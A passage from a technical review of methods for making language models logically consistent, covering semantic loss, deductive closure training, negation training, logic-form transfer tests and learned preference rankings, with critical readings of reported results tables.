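The second and third pairs are coherent, but they have a higher loss than the fourth, which is incoherent. The loss reaches zero only when the model is certain. If the probabilities were exactly 0.5 and 0.5, training would not move them in either direction, but even a small difference, such as 0.51 and 0.49, would grow until they reached 1 and 0. A penalty on how far the sum is from 1 would not penalize any coherent pair.

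The independence assumption causes this by making the loss behave like a penalty on single sampled answers. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari acknowledge in their longer paper, *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* (2025), that assuming independence can bias what the model learns. Pushing a model toward certainty does little harm if the question is whether an albatross is a bird and the model settles on the right answer, but it would seriously damage a model's forecasts.

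Other penalties for logical contradictions can have the same fault. Tascon-Morales, Márquez-Neila and Sznitman (2023), in *Logical Implications for Visual Question Answering Consistency*, penalize a model that answers questions about images for accepting a statement A but rejecting something A implies. Their formula gives a loss of 0.69 when both statements have a probability of 0.5, although those probabilities are coherent.

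Asher and Bhar (2024), in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, go further and argue that no language model can obey the sum rule. A model spreads its probability over all possible strings, so "A" and "not A" together get less than 1. This holds for the probability of writing a sentence, but LoCo-LMs use the probability of answering "yes" to two separate questions, and those can sum to 1. Asher and Bhar propose calculating the probability of a negated statement as one minus that of the original. This guarantees the rule wherever the software can find the negation, but does not train the model to follow it.

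### LoCo-LMs and new entities

Most of the LoCo-LM experiments also involve implications, such as "if an albatross is a bird, then it is an animal". An implication is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so a model could satisfy it by assigning a low probability to "an albatross is a bird". To prevent this, Calanzone and colleagues add to the rule that the first part is true. Both parts must then be true to satisfy the rule, and the loss becomes −log P(first part) − log P(second part). This is ordinary training on two labeled facts, except that the second label comes from the rule, so much of the benefit on implications may come from the extra labels.

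The 2024 experiments used BeliefBank, a collection of simple facts and 2,224 general implications. The training set had 1,072 facts about seven entities: an albatross, a computer, an ant, an adder, an ape, a cypress and a daffodil. The test set had 12,636 facts about 85 entities, mostly other animals and plants. The model was Macaw-Large, a question-answering model with 770 million parameters, which is small by current standards.

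Calanzone and colleagues compared the semantic loss with plain supervised fine-tuning and with ConCoRD, which repairs a model's answers at inference time. ConCoRD uses a second model to find conflicts among the answers and a solver to flip answers so that as many conflicts as possible are removed. In the table, F1 measures how well the model identifies true facts. The last column shows the share of implications the model respects, among those whose first part it accepts. Both scores range from 0 to 1.

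| Method | Training facts | F1 on test facts | Implications respected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaw-Large | None | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| ConCoRD | None | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Plain fine-tuning | First parts of rules | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| Semantic loss | First parts of rules | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 5% of all facts | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Semantic loss | 5% of all facts | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 75% of all facts | 0.97 | 0.98 |
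| Semantic loss | 75% of all facts | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The semantic loss did best when labels were scarce, and its advantage disappeared when they were plentiful. The most striking difference, 0.96 against 0.03, is due more to the weak baseline than to the loss. About nine in ten BeliefBank facts are false, and plain fine-tuning mostly taught the model to call everything false. The comparison with ConCoRD is also uneven, because ConCoRD was not trained on these facts. LoCo-LMs were faster, though, answering the questions in 2,405 seconds against 3,669 for ConCoRD.

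These results show transfer to new entities but cannot show transfer to new rules, because the training and test questions came from the same general implications.

### Rule types and answer words left out of training

The 2025 paper tests whether training on one rule transfers to others. Calanzone and colleagues trained one copy of Llama-2-7B, an old open-weight model from Meta, on negation, a second on implications with known facts, and a third on both. They tested all three on the 85 new entities, and the tests included reverse implication ("if it is not an animal, then it is not a bird"). The negation column below gives negation invariance.

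| Training | F1 on facts | Implication | Reverse implication | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Negation only | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Implication only | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

Calanzone and colleagues describe the transfer between rules as mostly positive. Five of the seven scores on untrained rules rose, counting scores for respecting the model's own beliefs as well as those for respecting the recorded facts. But the two falls were larger than any of the rises. Implication training lowered negation invariance from 0.34 to 0.01, and negation training lowered the share of implications the model respected, given its own beliefs, from 0.45 to 0.14.

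The implication-trained model got almost every plain fact right and gave almost every statement the same answer as its negation. The simplest explanation is that it ignored the word "not". But its scores on reverse implication don't entirely fit this explanation, because they were 0.07 with two sets of answer words and 0.96 with two others.

The answer words matter even more for the model trained only on negation. Its score of 0.48 is an average over four prompts with different answer words: "true" or "false", "yes" or "no", "correct" or "incorrect", and "right" or "wrong". Training used two of these pairs, apparently the first two.

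| Answer words | No training | Negation only | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| True / false | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Yes / no | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Correct / incorrect | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.76 |
| Right / wrong | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.78 |

No prompt produced a score near 0.48. The negation-trained model was almost perfectly consistent with two sets of words and contradicted itself nearly every time with the other two. With "correct" and "incorrect" it did far worse than before training. These results are very hard to reconcile with a model that answers from a single set of beliefs. Training seems to have fixed the contradictions only for particular forms of the question.

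Training on both rules generalized much better to the new answer words, perhaps because it also included known facts. Results were similar for a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, whose negation invariance rose from 0.42 to 0.80.

But even the model trained on both rules could judge the same statements very differently when the answer words changed. Calanzone and colleagues tested it on 2,635 statements from EntailmentBank, a collection of science explanations, counting every statement as true. It accepted 79% of them when asked for "yes" or "no" and only 33% when asked for "true" or "false". The implication-trained model answered "yes" to 2,557 statements and "no" to none. It scored at least 0.96 for respecting the implications in this collection, but this is weak evidence of transfer, because a model that accepts every statement cannot violate an implication between them.

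### Choosing a consistent set of statements to train on

Deductive Closure Training puts the consistency check into the selection of training data and leaves the loss alone. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, start from the observation that a model may judge the relation between two statements well even when it is wrong about the statements. Their method has four steps:

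1. Take a seed statement, which can come from a trusted source or from the model itself.
2. Have the model write statements that the seed implies and statements that contradict it.
3. Ask the model for the probability that each statement, including the seed, is true.
4. Find the most probable assignment of "true" and "false" that respects the implications and contradictions, and fine-tune the model on the result.

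For example, suppose the model gives a probability of 0.6 to a seed, 0.3 to a statement the seed implies, and 0.9 to a statement that contradicts the seed. If the seed is true, the implied statement must be true and the contradicting one false, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.018. If the seed is false, the other two can take their more likely values, false and true, which gives a probability of 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.252. The method therefore labels the seed false, even though the model initially gave it a probability of 0.6.

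The check compares each generated statement only with the seed, so when the seed is false, two generated statements that contradict each other can both count as true. A related statement that doesn't fit the seed counts against the seed, but one that fits doesn't count in its favor.

Akyürek and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7B with CREAK, a set of true and false claims about people, places and things. Accuracy rose from 71.7% to 83.5% with seeds that the model wrote itself and no outside labels. Without the step that enforces consistency, accuracy was 77.5%.

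They measured coherence on 250 pairs of similar claims with opposite truth values, such as "Zendaya was raised in the US" and "Zendaya was raised in Scotland". They report how often the model called both claims true. How often it called both false follows from the reported accuracy.

| Training | Both called true | Both called false | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompting) | 34.4% | 18.4% | 36.8% |
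| Seeds only | 20.4% | 28.8% | 47.6% |
| Contradictions | 12.0% | 36.8% | 47.6% |
| Implications and contradictions | 19.2% | 27.6% | 49.6% |

The drop from 34.4% to 12.0% in pairs with both claims called true overstates the gain in coherence, because the share with both called false rose almost as much. In total, the model gave both claims the same answer on 52.8% of pairs before training and on 46.8% to 49.2% afterwards. Calling both false can be consistent, since someone could have been raised in a third country, but it is always wrong on these pairs. Training made the model more accurate and more likely to call claims false, but did much less to help it tell the two claims apart. Most of the gain in pairs with both answers right also came from training on seeds alone.

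Deductive Closure Training did help with another kind of transfer. Models trained on "A is B" often can't answer questions that give B and ask for A, a failure known as the reversal curse. After ordinary fine-tuning on the names of celebrities' parents, Llama-2-7B correctly answered 2.2% of questions about the parents' children. With Deductive Closure Training, it answered 48.3%. But on two sets of facts linking people to descriptions, it answered only 10.7% and 15.7% of the reversed questions. The gains presumably depend on whether the model writes the reversed fact among its implications.

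### Whether models understand "not"

Researchers were training models on negation before today's chatbots existed. Asai and Hajishirzi (2020) added reversed comparison questions to the training data of question-answering models and penalized the models when their answers did not reverse. Hosseini and colleagues (2021) used unlikelihood training, which lowers the probability of the original answer after a negated prompt, so that "fly" becomes unlikely after "birds cannot".

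Later work found that the problem persisted. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) summarizes a 2023 study by Truong and colleagues, which found that larger models were sometimes even less sensitive to negation than smaller ones, though instruction tuning helped. It also cites García-Ferrero and colleagues' 2023 benchmark of about 400,000 sentences, on which fine-tuning improved results but did not fully solve the problem.

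Current models still make these errors. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then "What is not the capital of Spain?". Any other city would be a reasonable answer to the second question. On questions the models had first answered correctly, GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer 52% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 40%, and the open-weight models between 37% and 71%. The negated questions are odd, and a model may be treating "not" as a typing error, but that can't easily explain why models also repeat their answers when the question uses "by no means", which is unlikely to be a typing error.

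Models tended to repeat answers more often when they were more confident in them. To find the cause, Yoon and colleagues examined the internals of several open-weight models and found that "not" weakens the original answer and strengthens a default alternative of the same kind, such as Paris for capitals. The model repeats itself when the weakening is too small, or when the default alternative is the answer it should avoid. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that open-weight models contain parts that handle negation correctly, but that shortcuts in later layers override them. Removing those shortcuts greatly improved accuracy. So a wrong answer to a negated question doesn't prove that the model lacks the relevant knowledge.

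Yoon and colleagues' training method, ALiT, amplifies the effect that "not" already has. Suppose Madrid scores 6 points above Paris on the plain question but only 2 points above it on the negated one, so "not" has shifted the gap by 4 points. ALiT requires Paris to lead by 6 points on the negated question, which takes a shift of 12, so it triples the effect and trains the model to match the result. An added penalty keeps the answers to plain questions close to the original model's.

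They trained Gemma-3-12B, an open-weight Google model, on negated questions from one dataset and tested it on five others, including questions about images. The table shows the results on those five. Diversity is the share of answers within a category that differ from the most common answer.

| Training | Changed its answer | New answer of the right kind | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 96.6% | 80.1% |
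| Unlikelihood | 89.4% | 57.7% | 84.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 86.5% | 99.1% | 39.1% |
| Direct preference optimization | 99.2% | 52.6% | 83.7% |
| ALiT | 85.0% | 97.6% | 76.3% |

Every method generalized to the new datasets, but three relied partly on a shortcut. Unlikelihood training and direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor one answer over another, taught the model to avoid the original answer without ensuring that it named another city. Ordinary fine-tuning taught it to give a stock reply. On the training dataset, 92% of its answers within a category were the same. When the stock reply was the answer to avoid, the model changed its answer only 18.8% of the time, down from 34.2% before training.

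ALiT avoided these problems and barely affected general ability. The average over four standard benchmarks fell from 78.0% to 77.7%. It is less reliable when the model's top alternative is the forbidden answer. Yoon and colleagues report a change rate of 40.2% for such cases and 67.1% for the rest, but these figures are hard to reconcile with the 85% in the table.

It is still unclear whether this training carries over to other wordings of "not". The questions used "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means", but all four appeared in both training and testing. A proper test would leave one out of training, or use prefixes such as "un-" and opposites that contain no negation. In an example of such opposites from Tascon-Morales and colleagues, "Is this a vegetarian pizza?" and "Does the pizza have meat on it?" need opposite answers, but having learned only to react to the word "not" would not help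 a model give them.

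## Tests on logical forms left out of training

When Calanzone and colleagues trained a model on implications alone, its negation invariance collapsed. Other researchers have designed experiments specifically to test models on logical forms left out of training.

In most of these experiments the prompt contains the premises, so the model only has to decide what follows from them, without relying on its own beliefs. Coherent answers would then come from a single method of working out what premises imply, rather than from a single set of beliefs. A model that had learned such a method from "if P then Q" should do about as well when the premise is "not P, or Q", because the two are logically equivalent. If it had only learned a correction for "if" sentences, it should improve little on the other form and might apply the correction where it doesn't belong.

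### LoGIST: training on "if" and testing on its equivalents

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*, ran this test with a method called LoGIST. (They are not the Liu and colleagues who developed REPAIR.) Each problem lists some facts and rules about a person and asks whether a statement is true, false or uncertain. One rule is that if Aurora collects videodisks or appreciates film history, she contributes to film preservation. All 1,500 training problems state their rules as implications like this one. The test set has 900 new problems of the same kind, along with four rewritten versions of each:

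- Material implication turns "if P then Q" into "not P, or Q".
- Double negation turns P into "not not P".
- De Morgan's laws turn "P or Q" into "not both not-P and not-Q".
- The mixed version picks a rewriting at random for each step of the reasoning.

Without this training, three models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, changed their answers on 21% to 38% of problems between the original and the mixed version. That is about 20 percentage points more than between two runs on the same text. Listing the equivalence rules in the prompt barely helped.

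LoGIST gives the language model a second input. A program converts the formal version of the premises into a decision diagram, a flowchart that checks one basic fact at a time and ends at "true" or "false". If the order of the checks is fixed, equivalent premises always produce the same diagram. A small separate network turns the diagram into a vector, which the language model can use while it reads the problem. This network was trained to place diagrams with the same structure close together.

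The table shows accuracy in percent, first without LoGIST and then with it. PPO and GRPO are reinforcement learning methods, and here the reward depended only on the final answer.

| Model and training | Implication (trained) | Material implication | Double negation | De Morgan | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 68.3 → 69.3 | 58.8 → 60.4 | 62.5 → 65.0 | 63.1 → 64.7 | 63.5 → 65.1 |
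| Llama-3.1-8B, PPO | 71.0 → 70.8 | 61.4 → 65.5 | 62.1 → 65.7 | 59.0 → 64.5 | 61.8 → 64.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GRPO | 70.2 → 73.0 | 60.8 → 65.4 | 61.2 → 66.1 | 60.0 → 64.7 | 62.7 → 66.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, supervised | 66.2 → 67.4 | 57.9 → 60.7 | 61.0 → 63.8 | 60.1 → 61.6 | 60.4 → 63.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, PPO | 69.0 → 68.1 | 63.1 → 66.1 | 64.5 → 65.8 | 61.8 → 65.8 | 63.6 → 65.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO | 64.5 → 65.5 | 57.0 → 60.4 | 57.7 → 60.7 | 57.2 → 59.8 | 59.0 → 62.0 |

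The gains are consistent but small. For Llama with supervised training, they range from 1.0 to 2.5 points, and sampling error on 900 problems is about 1.6 points for each score. Scores improved on all four rewritten forms, but these are versions of the same 900 problems, so the four gains aren't independent evidence. The average gap between the trained form and the other four narrowed only from 6.3 to 5.5 points. With reinforcement learning, Llama gained more on the untrained forms, between 2.4 and 5.5 points.

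These gains look even smaller because the diagram can contain the answer. In an example from the paper, the diagram first asks whether Aurora contributes to film preservation, and "no" leads straight to "false". So the premises can all be true only if she contributes, and a simple program could determine this from the first step. The language model receives only a compressed version of the diagram, but clearly makes limited use of it. A version that put the whole diagram into the prompt as text did no better overall than ordinary supervised training.

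Consistency improved more than accuracy. With PPO, the share of Llama's answers that changed between the original and mixed versions fell from 30.6% to 13.9%, while accuracy rose by 2.4 points on the mixed version and barely changed on the original. These figures imply that at least 3 of the 17 points gained in consistency came from the model now giving the same wrong answer to both versions.

Some of the benefit may also come from clearer premises. The material-implication version of the Aurora rule starts with "It is not the case that" and continues with three statements joined by "or", so a reader could take it to deny all three. The diagram comes from the formula, which is unambiguous. LoGIST worked almost as well with imperfect formulas. When Llama itself translated the mixed problems into logic, only 73.6% of its translations had the right structure, but accuracy with GRPO was 65.6%,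 compared with 66.8% with correct formulas.

Liu, Dong and colleagues also tested LoGIST on FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by people, and on ProverQA, a larger generated set. Accuracy rose by 1.0 to 3.9 points on FOLIO and by 1.4 to 4.2 points on ProverQA. These results are weaker evidence of transfer, because the researchers first trained the models on each dataset's training problems.

LoGIST is weak evidence that training can give a model one way of reasoning for all logical forms, because equivalent problems come with identical diagrams, which already supply much of the consistency. The remaining gap between trained and untrained forms is what we would expect if training had repaired individual templates, but it could also reflect harder wording.

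### Small networks that learn negation piece by piece

In *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks*, Langedijk, Jumelet and Zuidema (2025) trained small networks from scratch, which gave them more control over the training data. The networks had to find variable values that make a given formula true. A transformer (the type of network behind language models) with about 1.8 million parameters solved 94% of new formulas when its training data included every combination of operators.

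They then built seven training sets, each leaving out one combination of symbols. Where they could, they rewrote the formulas instead of deleting them, so "not (a or b)" became "not a and not b". The transformers handled most of the missing combinations well. For example, a network trained without "not" applied to the variable b could still handle it. But transformers trained without "not" in front of "and", "or" or "exclusive or" failed when that combination appeared in the test. After training without "not (a or b)", none of the network types tested could solve even that short formula, although the training data contained many examples of its equivalent.

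This fits template repairs very well, at least for negation. Langedijk and colleagues conclude that the transformers had to learn a separate negation for each operator. The implications for large language models are less clear, because the ordinary text used in pretraining usually contains all these combinations.

### Two older tests with different results

Earlier work on language models had found both failure and success. In *Exploring Transitivity in Neural NLI Models through Veridicality*, Yanaka, Mineshima and Inui (2021) tested transitivity of inference, the rule that if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. They taught BERT, an early language model from Google, that "someone remembered that P" implies P but "someone hoped that P" does not. Separately, they taught it to judge whether one plain sentence implies another. They then tested it on inferences that combined the two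 steps.

If someone remembered that a cat was playing with a device, it follows that the cat was playing, but not that a boy was playing in the mud. Each inference has two steps, first from the remembering to the cat playing with a device, and then from that to the conclusion. When the first step held and the second didn't, BERT was right on only 8.9% of cases with everyday sentences and 0.4% with artificial ones. On the three other combinations of steps, it scored at least 99%. It had apparently learned to answer "yes" after verbs like "remember" and "no" after verbs like "hope", whatever the second sentence was. This shortcut gives the right answer in three of the four combinations, so overall accuracy on the everyday sentences was still 77%. People were right on 98.8% of the cases that BERT failed.

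Adding chained examples with just four verbs raised BERT's accuracy to 100%. But accuracy also improved when Yanaka and colleagues removed the plain-sentence inferences from the training data and kept the chained examples. A model that chained the steps should have needed both kinds of example, so BERT had probably learned the chained pattern as another template.

Saeed, Ahmadi and colleagues (2021) got a more encouraging result in *RULEBERT*. They trained RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, to apply rules that hold only with some probability, such as "people with a child in common are married". They trained it on 20 rules, tested it on 10 new ones, and compared it with models trained separately on each new rule. The table gives average accuracy.

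| New rules | Trained on 20 other rules | Trained on the tested rule |
|---|---|---|
| Five rules about familiar relations | 86.6% | 82.3% |
| Five rules about new relations | 89.5% | 91.9% |

So a model trained on 20 rules did about as well on an unfamiliar rule as a model trained on that rule. However, every rule had the same logical form, in which a conclusion follows if certain conditions hold. The prompt also stated the rule, so the model only had to apply it. This is transfer to new content within a trained form, which a template repair would also allow.

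The scores also overstate the model's ability. Saeed and colleagues generated eight kinds of question for each set of facts, and a model could answer six of them by checking whether the prompt lists the fact. A model that ignored the rule could therefore score about 75%.

The rule training showed one sign of transferring to a different task. RoBERTa often filled the blank with the same word in a sentence and in its negation, but it did so much less after the training. On one large group of facts, the overlap fell from 43.8% to 11.5%. However, the new words may still be wrong, and the part of the model that chose them had not been retrained to fit the rest, so disruption could account for some of the change.

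### Later tests favor reinforcement learning

Tests since 2025 suggest that the training method matters. In several of them, supervised fine-tuning still transfers poorly. *MatheMagic* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on eight altered rules of arithmetic and tested it on one left out of training. Its performance often fell, by 25.5% in one case, and otherwise barely improved. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), models fine-tuned on syllogisms (arguments like "all X are Y, all Y are Z, so all X are Z") did better than chance on conclusions left out of training, but models did much better with the premises in the prompt. Fine-tuning also worked better when the training data included inferences the model had drawn from such prompts.

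Reinforcement learning has done better. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) is a modern counterpart to the BERT experiment on chained steps. Its test questions require chaining facts together, including at least one relation that never appeared in training. Some models first learned the single steps and then practiced combining them with reinforcement learning. They lost less accuracy on longer chains than models trained only on worked examples.

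*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) compares reinforcement learning with supervised training on the same artificial logic problems, then tests the models on other logic puzzles. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 84.6% to 93.4% on one benchmark and from 64.7% to 75.1% on another. Supervised training lowered it to 35.9% on the first and 4.1% on the second. These drops mean the model lost abilities it already had, rather than merely failing to transfer what it learned. Rewarding the model at random changed little, so the gains from reinforcement learning depended on rewarding correct answers.

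*Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model's reasoning as well as its answer. The model, Proof-R1, has to name the premises and the rule behind every step. A solver then checks whether the premises could be true while the conclusion is false. If so, the step earns little reward and later steps can't rely on its conclusion.

Proof-R1 was trained on ProverQA and tested on FOLIO problems, some of which need rules for "all" and "some" that were absent from the training proofs. Accuracy rose only from 88.9% to 90.9%, but the share of steps that passed the solver's check rose from 64.5% to 82.6%. Supervised training lowered both figures slightly. Proof-R1's gains are the best evidence here for something broader than template repairs. Still, the original model could already use "all" and "some" fairly well, so Proof-R1 may have learned to apply familiar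 rules more carefully rather than to reason in a new way.

### Applying a rule where its meaning should block it

A model can also transfer a rule too widely. In an example from *RULEBREAKERS* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2025), the premises are that Anne is either in Stockholm or somewhere in Sweden, and that she is not in Sweden. By the standard rule "P or Q; not Q; therefore P", Anne is in Stockholm. Most people would reject this conclusion, because Stockholm is in Sweden and so the premises contradict each other. With Germany in place of Sweden, the same inference is fine.

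Chan and colleagues tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B that another developer had fine-tuned on propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". They asked the model whether each conclusion was correct given the context and common sense.

| Model | Accepts the conclusion in ordinary cases | Rejects it when meaning blocks it | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B before logic training | 94.7% | 65.7% | 60.7% |
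| After logic training | 97.2% | 20.7% | 19.0% |

The logic training raised scores by 2.5 points on ordinary cases and lowered them by 45 points on the others. The question called for common sense, so accepting the conclusion counted as an error in those cases, even though any conclusion follows logically from contradictory premises. A model with one set of beliefs, including that Stockholm is in Sweden, should detect the conflict, whereas one that matches the pattern of "or" and "not" would miss it. The result is therefore consistent with template repairs.

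A simpler explanation, however, is that the model merely became more likely to answer "yes". That would produce the same results, because the right answer is always "yes" in the ordinary cases and always "no" in the others. Testing for this would require arguments with an invalid form, such as "P or Q; Q; therefore P", but the dataset has none.

Results on ordinary cases can improve without such a large loss on blocked ones. The older model GPT-3.5 accepted 59.9% of the ordinary conclusions and rejected 90.9% of the blocked ones. With a system that translates the premises into symbols for a logic solver, it accepted 94.6% and rejected 32.6%. When it instead wrote out its reasoning in plain language, it accepted 91.8% and still rejected 71.8%.

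## Training some preferences and testing the ones left out

One way to test whether a model has learned a ranking, rather than just corrected separate comparisons, is to train it to prefer A to B and B to C, then ask it to choose between A and C. REPAIR can't provide this test because it adds the implied preference for A over C to the training data.

### Adding up separately learned values

Agarwal and Choudhury (2026), in *Geometry of Values*, tried a version of this test with moral values. They had GPT-4o write 12,000 dilemmas, each with two options that favor different values, with 4,000 dilemmas for each pair of honesty, justice and autonomy. In one, a teenager must decide whether to tell their parents that a younger sibling is lying about homework. The labels are somewhat noisy. This dilemma is labeled as honesty against autonomy, although the teenager in it wants to be fair. An automatic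 checker proposed edits to about a third of the dilemmas.

Some models already have a rough ranking of these values. Without instructions, GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, chose honesty over justice in 57% of the English dilemmas, justice over autonomy in 70%, and honesty over autonomy in 70%. From the first two rates, the Bradley-Terry model predicts 75% for the third.

Before training, Agarwal and Choudhury's models, Llama-3.2 with 1 and 3 billion parameters, had no such ranking and mostly picked whichever option came first. The researchers trained a separate copy for each preference, using 3,200 dilemmas. Each copy then chose the intended option in at least 98% of new generated dilemmas and more than 90% of dilemmas written by people. These dilemmas were new stories about a pair of values used in training, so they don't test a preference left out of training.

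To get untrained preferences, Agarwal and Choudhury did arithmetic on the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Subtracting a model's original weights from its trained ones gives the change that training made. One might expect to reverse a preference by subtracting this change from the original model, but the resulting model wrote garbage. The researchers think this is because training had also taught the model to follow the answer format, and the subtraction reversed that too. Their solution separates the two effects:

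1. Take two copies trained on opposite preferences, such as justice over autonomy and autonomy over justice, and average their changes. The preferences should roughly cancel, leaving what both copies learned about how to answer.
2. Take the change for the preference to be reversed, such as honesty over justice, and remove the part that points in this shared direction.
3. Add some of the shared change to the original model and subtract some of what remained after step 2. Choose both amounts by trying many combinations on separate dilemmas.

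Suppose the model had only three weights. The opposite copies might then have changed by (2, 1, 0) and (2, −1, 0). The average of these changes, (2, 0, 0), is the shared direction. If the honesty-over-justice copy changed by (3, 0, 1), removing the shared direction leaves (0, 0, 1), and subtracting a multiple of that remainder reverses the preference.

With this method, the larger model kept at least 97% of the accuracy of direct training, except on honesty and justice in Hindi, where it kept 85%. But when Agarwal and Choudhury combined the changes for two preferences to produce the third, the results were close to random, even after an extensive search for how much of each change to use.

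They explain this by the angles between the preference changes, which were all above 80° and close to 90°, where changes don't overlap. A shared ranking might produce a different angle. Suppose the model had a score for each value, and raising the scores for honesty, justice and autonomy moved the weights along three perpendicular vectors of equal length, h, j and a. Training honesty over justice would then change the weights by h − j, and training justice over autonomy would change them by j − a. These add up to h − a, the change for honesty over autonomy. The angle between the first two changes would be 120°, because j appears in them with opposite signs. Nearly orthogonal changes don't fit this picture, which suggests that what one copy learned about justice had little to do with what the other learned.

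However, this is weak evidence about how a single model would learn the values. Large networks can produce the same behavior with many different sets of weights, and two unrelated changes to millions of weights are nearly orthogonal. Each copy also started from the original model and was trained on only one pair of values, so nothing pushed the copies to represent justice in the same way. Training one model on both preferences would be different because every update would change weights used for both.

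The experiment should therefore train one model to prefer honesty to justice and justice to autonomy, then test it on the existing dilemmas about honesty and autonomy. A second run should reverse both trained preferences, since a model may already favor honesty over autonomy before training.

### Training one network on neighboring pairs

Small networks trained on several comparisons together can infer the missing ones. In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave seven images a fixed order from A to G and trained a small transformer only on neighbors, such as A and B or B and C. The network did better than chance on pairs at every distance and best on pairs that were far apart. Memorizing the neighboring pairs would have fit the training data equally well, so the network tended to form a ranking that the data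 did not require.

This tendency disappeared when the researchers changed how the network received the order. Every prompt now contained new images and listed the comparisons between neighbors, while the training questions still asked only about neighbors. This network learned to find the matching pair in the prompt and copy its label. It answered questions about neighbors very well but could not infer the order of distant items, except when one of them was at an end of the ranking. It could learn to order distant items when training included distant pairs.

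Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, found that a network can form a ranking and then lose it. Small transformers trained on neighboring pairs arranged their internal representations of the items along a line, and with 15 items the correlation between position on the line and true rank reached 0.96. This required weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Accuracy on trained pairs reached its maximum almost immediately, while accuracy on distant pairs rose later and then declined with further training. Singh reports results from the point where accuracy on distant pairs peaked, so they show the best case.

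Singh explains the line by giving each item a score, requiring neighbors' scores to differ by at least γ, and minimizing the sum of squared scores. For three items, the solution is −γ, 0 and γ. The outer items' scores differ by 2γ, so comparing them is easier than the trained comparisons between neighbors. But this argument assumes that the network gives each item one score, which already guarantees transitivity, so it doesn't explain why a network would use scores.

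The effect of distance can still help distinguish a ranking from step-by-step reasoning. A model that compares noisy positions on a scale should be more accurate on distant items, because they are easier to tell apart, while a model that chains comparisons should be less accurate, because distant items take more steps and each step can go wrong. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (Russin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports both patterns in language models. Accuracy rose with distance for familiar facts, such as which of two countries has more people, but fell with distance for invented people whose heights were compared in the prompt. This held for 15 of 18 models, so a language model may have a ranking of familiar items and still need to chain comparisons of new ones.

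Teaching language models a new ranking has had mixed results. In *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) added new words to two older models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and trained only the representations of those words. Neither model could reliably infer comparisons between distant items when trained only on statements about neighbors, such as "v1 is less than v2". Llama succeeded when training also included contrasting statements, but some of these were about distant pairs, such as "v3 is not less than v1", so the model could have found the answer by reversing a statement it had seen. Accuracy was higher for items farther apart in the order, which favors the explanation that the model learned a ranking.

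### Teaching a model a utility function

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) used a complete scoring rule, rather than a few comparisons, to teach a model preferences. They first tested 12 existing models, all somewhat behind today's frontier, on choices between investment portfolios. The prompt gave each portfolio's expected return and standard deviation (a measure of risk), and the model answered with one letter and no reasoning. They then checked six requirements, scoring each from 0 to 1.

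| Requirement | What a coherent chooser does | Range across 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answers with one of the listed options | 0.758–1.000 |
| Monotonicity | Prefers a portfolio with higher return and lower risk | 1.000 |
| Continuity | Passes through indifference as a portfolio gradually improves | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | Prefers A to C if it prefers A to B and B to C | 0.857–1.000 |
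| Reflexivity | Chooses equally often between two identical portfolios | 0.000–0.836 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keeps the same odds between two portfolios when a clearly worse one joins them | 0.122–0.920 |

Transitivity was high compared with the 0.5 that coin flips would score on this measure. The paper's text gives 0.957 as the lowest score, but its table lists 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku. Buchanan and Foster averaged each preference over both orders of presentation before looking for cycles, which removes much of the effect of position bias.

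The same models were very sensitive to features that should not matter. Several chose the same label almost every time when both portfolios were identical. Among the seven open-weight models, position alone decided 14% of the choices that traded return against risk and 42% of those designed to be close to a tie, but none where one portfolio was clearly better. Adding a clearly worse third portfolio also changed the odds between the other two, often by a lot. A score of 0.5 on independence corresponds to a threefold change in those odds.

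Buchanan and Foster then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to follow the utility function

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return in percent, σ is the standard deviation, and a larger β means more aversion to risk. They trained one version with β = 0.0001, which is nearly indifferent to risk, and another with β = 0.0045. Consider a portfolio with a 5% return and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with 12% and 45%. With the small β, their utilities are about 5.0 and 11.8, so the riskier portfolio wins. With the large β, they are about 4.4 and 2.2, so the safer one wins.

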